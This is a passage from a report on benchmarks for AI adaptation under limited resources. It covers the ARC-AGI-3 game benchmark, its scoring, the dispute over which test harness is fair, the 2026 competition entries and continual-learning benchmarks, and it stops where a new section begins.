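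The comparison includes two players that don't use a model. One does nothing, and the other makes random valid moves as fast as it can. Doing nothing usually makes no progress in a game that waits for the player, but in a real-time game it may score points by surviving for a while. The random player shows roughly how much a player can score through speed alone, so a model that scores lower has lost more by being slow than it gained by choosing its moves.

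*AutoPILOT* mostly runs its models at low reasoning effort, but it also compares low effort with high for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. This comparison directly tests the real-time condition, because only the amount of thinking changes while the model and the game stay the same. However, a person chooses the effort setting, whereas under AIKR the system should decide for itself when to react at once and when it has time to think.

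### Changing a task and changing it back

A learner's knowledge can also become insufficient when the rules of its world change. Researchers can test this with an ABA design, in which a learner practises one version of a task (A), then a changed version (B), then the original again. A convenient task is cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it.

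In the first phase the controls work normally, and the learner practises until its performance is steady. The tester then swaps the controls without warning, so that a push to the left moves the cart right and the old habit makes the pole fall faster. The tester records how far performance drops and how long the learner takes to recover. In the third phase the tester restores the normal controls and compares the learner's first few attempts with its performance at the end of the first phase.

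Suppose three systems take this test, and each system's score is the average number of seconds, out of 100, that the pole stays up.

| | Frozen controller | Learner that overwrites | Learner that keeps both |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of phase 1, normal controls | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Start of phase 2, swapped controls | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| End of phase 2, swapped controls | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Start of phase 3, normal controls | 95 | 5 | 80 |

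The second learner adapts to the swap but loses its original skill, which is catastrophic forgetting on a small scale. The third keeps most of what it learned. The frozen controller scores best in phase 3 because it learned nothing in phase 2, so a good phase 3 score counts as retention only if the system also adapted in phase 2. If the tester swaps the controls several more times, a learner that recovers faster after each swap has also learned the more general fact that the controls can change.

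Wang's NARS should suit this kind of test, since he designed it for AIKR. In his 2022 report, which contains proposals but no experiments, Wang suggests testing how efficiently NARS uses resources by comparing its answers at different times or with different amounts of memory. A system that works in real time should have some answer after one second and usually a better one after ten. If one version of NARS answers a question as well in five seconds as another does in ten, the first is more efficient on that question.

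A new version of a system that does better on one kind of task may not be more efficient overall. Wang points out that changing how the system divides its resources can improve its performance on one kind of task at the expense of another. If a new version gives more memory to what a robot sees and less to what it hears, it will do better in some surroundings and worse in others. Wang thinks of such versions as having different "personalities" and roughly equal intelligence. He therefore recommends testing on varied tasks, and accepts that testers will not always be able to rank two versions.

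Comparing NARS with an ordinary learning algorithm is harder. Wang holds that such comparisons measure intelligence only if both systems' designers had a similar idea of what intelligence is. An ABA test of NARS and Q-learning, the algorithm from the 2011 prototype, would at least measure changes in performance as well as its level. But as with the ARC puzzles, the result would depend partly on how well developers translated the task into statements for NARS.

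A good result on cart-pole would also leave most of AIKR untested. The learner has two possible actions, and four numbers describe the whole situation (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning), so almost any computer has enough memory for what it must learn. The usual simulation also pauses until the learner chooses its next push, so slow thinking doesn't lower its score. A system that keeps two versions of one skill may fail when a thousand skills compete for the same memory, or when it has to recognize which of many earlier situations has returned. Testing that would require a far larger set of tasks, run in real time.

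### Nine hours on one graphics card

The largest recent test with imposed limits is the 2026 ARC Prize competition on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 for a perfect score. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) report in *Guessing Without Momentum* that each entry had nine hours to play 110 hidden games on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, without internet access. Their own entry played ten games at a time, which gave each game about 48 minutes.

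Frieder's model had 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 352 gigabytes, more than three times what the card could hold. Frieder therefore removed some of the network's specialised parts, called experts, stored the remaining ones at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed model to imitate the full one. The entry also moved part of the model's record of earlier text to the computer's main memory and used a small program to suggest the next few words, which sped up the large model.

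Frieder's system learned only through the model's context and a set of files, without training its weights on the test games. For each game, a copy of the model proposed possible rules and tested them a few moves at a time. It then wrote down the rules it had confirmed, the ones it had ruled out and any code worth reusing. These files remained available when the context filled up and the model had to start a new one. One submission switched to different weights after six hours, but Frieder had trained those beforehand with rewards, so the switch was not learning during the test.

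Frieder's best submission scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%, and that nobody won the prize for a perfect score.

Several months earlier, scores had been very low. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that the winner of the first milestone, due 30 June, scored 1.21 under the same nine-hour limit. Because the hardware and time were fixed, developers of later entries must have found ways to do more with the same resources, probably in large part by using better open models as they became available.

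Individual scores are less reliable than the overall trend. Aioanei and colleagues submitted nine runs, which averaged 29.4 and varied by about three points. The best run scored 34.38, which was the score on the leaderboard. A gap of a few points between two entries may therefore be luck, especially if one team had more attempts.

Their experiments also show how a limit can make sensible advice harmful. One added a computed summary to every turn, including what recent moves had done and which had failed. Playing ten games per run on the competition's type of card, the model completed 43, 42 and 41 levels in three runs with the summaries, and 45 in both runs without them. One likely reason is that the summaries took up space, so the harness had to cut the model's own notes and history more often.

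In another experiment, the model was trained to check its ideas about a game more carefully. It then checked them far more often and wrote longer replies, but completed fewer levels of new games in the same time. The extra checking might have helped with a week for each game, but a 48-minute limit requires judging which ideas are worth checking, and the training had not taught the model to do that.

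Banwait's entry, which scored 16.53, is a clear example of dividing resources among tasks. In a practice run on 25 public games, only ten could use the card at once. A scheduling rule favoured games in which the next level was worth more and gradually moved time away from games in which the model was stuck. When a game's history exceeded 118,000 tokens, another rule dropped the oldest turns until it was below 55,000 but kept the model's notes. Banwait wrote both rules in advance, and they did not change with experience, which weakens the case for calling this adaptation under scarcity by Wang's definition. The model made the smaller decision of what to write in its notes.

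That practice run lasted 8.2 hours and completed 143 of 183 levels. The hidden test had more than four times as many games and about the same amount of time, so it was harder partly because there was less time for each game. The hidden games may also have been harder, and Banwait calculates the public and hidden results differently, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference in results was due to the time limit.

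The competition imposed a deadline and capped computation and memory, but it did not create scarcity in the other two ways, because the games do not advance until the player moves and no urgent new game interrupts an old one. The nine-hour limit did not cover preparation, so teams could spend months training a model and testing their harness on the public games, with as much computing power as they could afford.

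## Learning unknown games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small video game. The player has to find out by playing what the rules are and what counts as winning, whereas ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come with examples. The fewer actions the player needs, the higher the score. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the foundation built the games and how it scores players.

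### A game as the player meets it

One of the public games, tu93, has nine levels. The developers have longer names for their games but don't publish them, because a name could give away what a game is about.

The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and a list of available actions. A game can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on particular cells. Nothing explains which shapes matter, which ones the player controls or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying actions. Pressing a key might move a small shape one step, and pressing it again might do nothing because the shape has reached a line. After a few moves, the player can guess that the lines are walls and that the game is some kind of maze.

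The next level begins as soon as the player meets the winning condition. The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. The maze game tu93 has guards and moving patrols as well as walls. A player who can find a way through the maze still has to work out what the guards do and where a patrol will be a few moves later.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nine of the thirteen members of the public who tried the game tu93 completed it. The other four each completed four levels or fewer.

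An AI model gets the same grid as text, with a number for each colour. At launch, its instructions began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explained how to reply. OpenAI notes that models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them, so they have no particular reason to limit the number of actions they take.

### Four abilities

ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities. Exploration means acting to get information, such as pressing a key to see what moves. Modelling means turning that information into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out what to aim for without being told. Planning and execution means finding a series of actions that reaches the goal, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

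The older puzzles mostly tested modelling. Exploration is the most important addition for anyone who defines intelligence as adaptation, because a system that can choose its own experiments can also waste them. Goal-setting is narrower here than its name suggests, because the designer has already fixed the goal of each level and the player has to guess it.

The score combines all four. A model that never leaves the second level may have misread the rules, or understood them and pursued the wrong goal. ARC Prize publishes replays of the runs so that researchers can look for the cause.

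### Making the games unfamiliar but solvable

The games rely on the same kind of core knowledge as the older puzzles, plus basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go".

To check that two games were different enough, the developers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. This test applies the idea behind Chollet's formula, which uses shared program length to represent shared knowledge. It compares the games only with one another, but the developers also tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games.

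ARC Prize also checked that levels were hard to complete by luck. It considered a level too easy if random moves would complete it more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed better odds on tutorial levels. For example, random play completes the first level of ls20, a public game, once in 355 attempts.

The finished test has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each, one semi-private and one fully private. ARC Prize uses these hidden sets as it uses those of ARC-AGI-2.

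ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. But in its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects systems to score lower on them. The one direct comparison available from July supports the report, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness. Whichever set is harder, public and semi-private scores are not interchangeable.

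### The people who set the standard

ARC Prize reports testing 486 members of the general public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. The participants had no special training and made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with no one playing the same game twice. Half the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Testers asked people to stop an attempt after about 20 minutes and cut them off after 30.

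About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that each game met this standard. ARC Prize recorded 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) completed the game. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

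### The scoring formula

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, *h* is the human baseline, roughly the number of actions that a typical successful player needed, and *a* is the number that the AI system took:

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 actions.

| Actions taken by the system | *h* / *a* | Level score |
|---|---|---|
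| 150 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 30 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 1.5, reduced to 1.15 | 132% |

A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. Thinking, taking notes and running code do not count as actions, because they don't change the game. Squaring the ratio penalizes inefficiency more heavily, so a system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the marks instead of half.

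The last row shows an inconsistency in the report. The formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows a level score of 132%, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation also gives the maximum as 1.15.

Levels then count in proportion to their number, so level 4 counts four times as much as level 1:

game score = min(Σ *l* over completed levels / Σ *l* over all levels, Σ *l* × level score / Σ *l* over all levels)

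Here *l* is the level number. In tu93 the nine level numbers add up to 45, so the last level is worth 20% of the game and the tutorial about 2%. The first term limits the score of a player who gets stuck. Someone who completes only the first four levels of tu93 can score at most 10/45, or 22%, however well they play. The total score is the average over all the games.

The inconsistency about the cap can matter when a system completes a whole game. If a system reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes twice the baseline number of actions on the fifth, the formula gives it a score of (10 × 1.3225 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 = 96.5%. With a maximum of 115% per level, it scores 85%.

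To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that uses more than five times the median number of human actions on a level. Levels are played in order, so a model stopped on level 3 can't attempt levels 4 to 9, which carry most of the score. The report calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow success would earn less than 4% of that level's score, but a model that starts slowly and would have learned quickly afterwards loses much more than that.

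momom2, a pseudonymous forum writer, compares the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The objection is that the scoring punishes play below the human standard and hides play above it. There is something in this. The 100% for people refers to whether at least two of about ten could finish a game, while the figure for AI is an average of squared efficiencies, and the average tester falls far short of 100% on that scale. But a better comparison would still have shown a large gap at launch, between about 48% for people on the public games and less than 1% for the best models on the hidden ones.

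### A baseline that changed in April

At launch, the human baseline on each level was the second-best first-time player. On 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation replaced this with the median player and raised the cap on each level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline. The September results for GPT-6 Astra use the median.

More precisely, the baseline is the "upper median" among the people who completed the level. This is the third-best result if four people completed it and the sixth-best if ten did. If only two people finished a game, the baseline for its last level is the second-best result, so the new rule makes no difference.

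ARC Prize gives two reasons for the change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one of the best players partly reflected luck. Also, under the old cap, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score less than 100%.

The foundation estimates that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is as much as the best model scored at launch, so small differences among the spring models mean little. The effect on a single level can be far greater. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a system that also took 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. Passing the human baseline therefore now means playing more efficiently than a typical successful player, rather than more efficiently than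 one of the best.

### From under 1% to 100%

The winner of a preview competition in summer 2025, which used three hidden games, scored 12.58%. It was a small network that learned during play to predict which actions would change the screen. The leading language models did much worse on the full test when it came out in March.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
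| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Official | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
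| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

"Official" refers to the minimal setup that ARC Prize used for every model until the summer. In September, ARC Prize began reporting two kinds of results, one with a similarly minimal Standard harness and one with a Provider Adapter, which uses the model developer's memory features.

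The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5's score in July was almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games no model had solved before and translated games into algebraic notation, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do.

ARC Prize's main table, *Results*, lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 without naming a harness. These figures match the Provider Adapter results, but a reader who sees only that table could easily assume the models achieved them under the same conditions as the 0.5% in March.

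### OpenAI's two settings

The argument about harnesses became serious on 29 July, when OpenAI published an analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The company had noticed that the model was slow to act and made little progress, and it found two causes in the official harness.

One was that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

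The other was a limit on how much of the game's history the model could see. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds no more than about 42 screens. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of a level before the model finished it.

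OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking from one action to the next. Compaction summarises a history that has grown too long instead of cutting off the oldest part. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores aren't comparable, because OpenAI's model played the public games and Anthropic's played the semi-private ones. The article also raises the more serious question of whether ARC Prize got its official results for OpenAI's models through an older interface, without memory features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, test conditions differed between the two models even in the official harness, and part of Opus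 5's lead in July may have come from the extra memory features.

The Decoder reports that Chollet, in his reply, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

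### Which harness is the fair one?

ARC Prize's original position was stricter. The report argues that an AGI would not need special outside help with a new task, and that a score achieved with an elaborate harness measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness. As evidence, it cites a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The report concludes that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones.

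The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The report names three games that the harness builders worked with, and tr87 is not among them. If the builders had never seen tr87, the 97.1% result shows that their harness carried over to at least one new game. The failure on bp35 could be due to the game's difficulty, since it is one of the hardest public games for people too.

There is better evidence that a harness can account for much of a model's score. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% in the official harness. Schema reran games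 with a low score and kept the better result. Its designers also built it for games of this kind, and Chollet wants to exclude harnesses built that way.

Since September, ARC Prize has used two general harnesses, which differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between actions, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort. The table rounds costs to the nearest hundred dollars.

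| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

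The amount of reasoning strongly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly affects them with the Provider Adapter. A model that remembers its reasoning can apparently spread it over many moves. The oddest result is the 35.2% score without any reasoning, which is twice the score at low effort. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

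The case for the Standard harness is that every model plays under the same simple conditions, so differences in score are easier to attribute to the models. The model also has to decide what to remember, and anyone can read its notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way.

The case for the Provider Adapter is that the Standard harness gives models a handicap that no human player had. People playing tu93 remember their reasoning between moves, while a model under the Standard harness loses its reasoning after each move and starts again from a few notes. Companies train and sell their models to work with retained reasoning, so removing it tests a system that nobody uses. ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to use the same procedure for people and machines as far as possible, and the adapter comes closer to that in this respect.

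The model and the memory both contributed to GPT-6 Astra's score, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) oversimplifies in its title. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's two settings, while Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games with much the same features, so most of that difference must come from the newer model. Scores on the Standard harness also rose, from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra.

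The adapter's result is the better evidence of whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, because a general-purpose system did so on hidden games with settings that its maker had not designed for them. The Standard harness is now more useful for comparing models, because it separates their scores more widely. Faisal reports that in December Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100% and Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5%. Fable 5.2 has 97.72% in ARC Prize's main table, presumably with the adapter too.

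### How GPT-6 Astra played

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer actions per level. The score does not reflect most of this lead because it is capped at 100%.

Comparing the number of actions favours the machine somewhat, because a model can think between moves for as long as it likes without lowering its score. The human players had 90 minutes to get through about nine games and earned $5 for each one they finished, so they had a reason to be quick but no similar reason to save actions. People playing this way will often press a key to see what happens instead of thinking it through. Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but this doesn't show that it learned them in less time or with less thought.

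Its notes give some idea of how it managed this. In the game s5i5 it developed a shorthand for the state of the game and its plans. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists three changes, in order, to mechanisms it identified by colour number. It also recorded which cell to click for each operation. In another game it noted its position, the turn number, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic models of the games. Other models had written similar notes, but theirs were less precise and less dense.

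ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat with the guards and another for the movements of the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to a textbook case of building a model of the game and correcting it. However, the human players had no computer to help them, and ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

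In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomes the symbolic models. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs them. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The games can't settle the question of robustness, because a short set of exact rules is enough to describe what happens in each of them.

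The semi-private set has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game and the best Standard run about $475. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for a success. If people completed the hidden games as often as the public ones, they cost about $35 per completed game, about a tenth of what Astra cost with the adapter. ARC Prize also calculates that the energy a player's brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. That figure makes people look far cheaper, but it leaves out everything else a person needs.

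All twelve Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a single run. Better results generally cost less, as a model that retains what it has worked out doesn't have to spend tokens working it out again. On the games that Astra completed in both harnesses, the adapter roughly halved the number of tokens and made the runs 3.66 times as fast.

### The expectation that failed

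ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems in the number of actions they used. It thought that even an AI system that completed a game would probably need many more actions than a person to explore it. This was a reasonable guess in 2025, when the two best entries in the preview competition both searched through as many actions as possible.

The expectation turned out to be wrong for the leading models. ARC Prize now says they almost always either fail to understand a game or understand its rules and then play about as efficiently as people do. The expectation still holds for systems that search by brute force.

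This weakens the argument for squaring the ratio. ARC Prize squared it to separate systems that play almost as well as people from those that need far more actions, but if few leading models fall between failure and human efficiency, a simple count of completed levels would rank them similarly. Counting actions was still useful because it showed that Astra needed less experience than people. A count of completed levels would have rated a system that finished every game through extensive trial and error just as highly.

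The foundation predicted in its report that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' own products, and this prediction held up well too. Retained reasoning and compaction, which decided the September results, were by then standard features of OpenAI's interface.

### What the games test of adaptation

ARC-AGI-3 does better than the older puzzles on several of the six requirements that follow from defining intelligence as adaptation. The hidden games were new to everyone outside ARC Prize when they appeared, and the player gets no examples. Every action gives the player experience, and actions beyond the baseline lower the score, so the test penalizes slow learning. Experience is part of the denominator in Chollet's formula, and the number of actions is a workable substitute for it.

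The test also rewards learning within a game, because the later levels depend on the earlier ones and count most towards the score. But its single score doesn't separate finding out the rules from carrying out the solution, so a system that recognises a type of game from its training can score as well as one that has worked everything out during play. For people, ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions a level requires once someone knows the rules, and compares this with the best first attempts. The difference is the number of extra actions used to explore. A tester could measure the same thing in an AI system by letting it play each game a second time with its memory intact and counting how many fewer actions it takes.

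The *ARC-AGI-3* report warns that, as with the older puzzles, developers can prepare for the format by training on similar, generated games. ARC Prize therefore intends its main leaderboard for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the games, though it cannot check this with certainty.

ARC-AGI-3 is weakest on time, because its games wait for the player to act. ARC Prize designed them this way to test reasoning rather than reflexes. Only the offline competition that Frieder entered set a deadline for the whole run.

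The worlds are also simpler than the ones Wang has in mind. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a careful player can establish a rule from a single observation. With any randomness, the player would need repeated trials and would have to decide how many were enough. The games are closed-ended too. Each has fixed rules and a final level, and nothing happens in it that its designer did not provide for.

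A model also carries nothing over between games, because it keeps its notes from level to level but discards them at the end of each game. A person who played nine games in a session probably got better at exploring them, for example by learning to try every key first. An AI system could learn the same thing, but it would have to relearn it in each of the 55 games, so the score does not measure whether the system could learn it once and reuse it in later games.

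## Testing whether experience accumulates: continual-learning benchmarks

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, several other 2026 benchmarks let a system keep its experience from one task or attempt to the next. They test continual learning, which means improving over a sequence of tasks while keeping what is still useful from earlier ones.

### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) traces the main obstacle back to 1989, when researchers trained neural networks on one task after another. All the tasks used the same weights, so training on a new task could overwrite what the network had learned for an old one. In 2016 and 2017, researchers tried remedies for this catastrophic forgetting, such as mixing old examples into the new training, limiting changes to the weights and adding new parts to the network.

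A network that never changed would forget nothing, but it would also learn nothing. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge "stability" and the ability to take in new knowledge "plasticity". A nurse who moves to another hospital needs both, because she has to remember how to take blood and learn where the new hospital keeps its needles.

A language model with frozen weights can't forget by overwriting them, but it can fail in similar ways. Its harness may drop the oldest part of the history, or the model may keep relying on an outdated note. The model may also react too strongly to the latest result. Asawa and colleagues give an example from a task of forecasting furniture sales. One system, correcting for an apparent overestimate, forecast sales of a bed frame in New York at about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later, it corrected for an apparent underestimate and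 forecast a rise from 321 to 580. The underlying growth rates in this task never change, so taking sales from earlier years into account should have prevented both swings.

Asawa and colleagues split normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves through experience, into stability and plasticity. They calculate stability from the first problem in each phase of a task, when the system has only older experience to draw on, and plasticity from all the other problems.

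Suppose a task has ten problems and its rules change after the fifth. Without memory, a system scores 0.4 on every problem, out of a maximum of 1. With memory, it scores 0.4 on the first problem, 0.8 on the next four, 0.2 on the sixth because its old knowledge misleads it, and 0.7 on the last four. Its average with memory is 0.66, so the normalised gain is 0.26 / 0.6 = 43.3%. The first and sixth problems contribute (0 − 0.2) / 10 / 0.6 = −3.3%, and the other eight contribute (4 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 / 0.6 = 46.7%. This system is very plastic, but its older experience lowered its score when the rules changed.

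The stability part has two weaknesses. It depends on very few problems, one of which comes before the system has any experience. It also measures how well old knowledge carries over to a new phase, whereas forgetting in the original sense shows up only when an old task returns. One of the benchmark's tasks does bring old situations back. Over 120 poker hands, the system plays an opponent who calls every bet, then an aggressive one, then the first again, then a cautious one, and finally the aggressive one again. This extends the ABA design of the cart-pole test.

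### Why a string of ordinary questions is not enough

A tester might hope to measure continual learning by giving a system a hundred existing test questions in a row and letting it remember them. If the questions are about unrelated things, the answer to one is no help with the next. A capable model will score well throughout and a weaker one badly throughout, and neither has learned anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore require three things of every task in Continual Learning Bench:

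- **Headroom.** Every system has to start well below the maximum.
- **Shared structure.** The problems have something in common that a system can discover and use, such as the layout of a database or the habits of an opponent. Nobody tells the system what it is.
- **A way to learn.** Earlier problems have to produce evidence that helps with later ones, for instance error messages or the results of earlier predictions.

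Two or three specialists in the field checked each task to see whether it was realistic and whether experience would help. The six tasks that passed are querying a database, fixing software bugs, forecasting sales, estimating survival from an invented disease, mapping radio transmitters and playing poker.

Old questions can still be useful if testers select them carefully. For the software task, Asawa and colleagues themselves took 19 bug reports from an existing benchmark, all from two code repositories. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues built whole streams from existing tasks that share a repository, a database or a set of apps. Such streams are weaker on headroom, because a model may have learned about a public repository in training.

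### A database that changes halfway

The database task consists of 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. The system has to work out for itself what ten tables with obscure names contain. Verified purchases are in a column called "vrf", for example, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores zero.

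For one question, the system must count verified electronics purchases. A system that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 14/15, or 93%, while one without memory needs two or three and still scores at least 80%. Saving a few queries therefore affects the score much less than avoiding a wrong answer.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics get a new price column with updated prices, but the old column stays. The dates of musical-instrument reviews move into separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the old dates disappear. A query that worked before often still runs but now gives a wrong answer with no error message. The system has to detect this and correct what it learned earlier, while keeping the facts that still hold.

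Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this task, scoring 22.05 out of 40 in stateful runs and 8.20 in stateless ones. Its normalised gain was (22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20) = 43.6%. Asawa and colleagues report that systems often kept early mistaken beliefs about the database even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

### Full history against dedicated memory

Sonnet 4.6 had the best normalised gain over all six tasks, 25.4%. It used the simplest arrangement, a harness that keeps the entire history in the model's context. The table gives the gain, in per cent, for the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested with more than one kind of memory.

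| What the system keeps | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1 | 25.4 | 6.2 |
| Notes that the model writes and revises | 7.8 | 18.2 | 9.4 |
| Mem0: extracted facts, with the ten most relevant retrieved at each step | 20.2 | – | – |
| ACE: a list of lessons, updated after each problem | 8.6 | – | – |
| One long session in Codex or Claude Code | 14.6 | 23.9 | – |

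Keeping the full history beat most, but not all, of the dedicated memory systems. Mem0 matched the full history for GPT-5.4, and notes did slightly better than it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the margins of error overlap. ACE was by far the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a run of all six tasks, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

A summary can lose details that matter later, and a mistaken lesson can do lasting damage because the evidence against it is gone. The clearest case of harm is in the poker task, where Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) without memory but only 115 when it kept notes. For instance, a note that the opponent always calls is useful against the first opponent, but a model that still relies on it will lose chips when the next opponent plays differently.

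Systems can also fail to use information they have. In the task about the invented disease, one system had relevant findings from earlier studies in its notes when it reached the fifteenth. It classified 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave the same estimate for all of them. Gain alone also doesn't show how well a system forecasts. Sonnet 4.6 with notes had the largest gain of any system on this task but also the lowest score, because it had done even worse without notes.

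The models tested, which also include Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so their 25.4% is a poor guide to what December's models can do. Each task had between 12 and 120 problems, so it was also short compared with months of work in one job.

### Invented rules and repeated attempts

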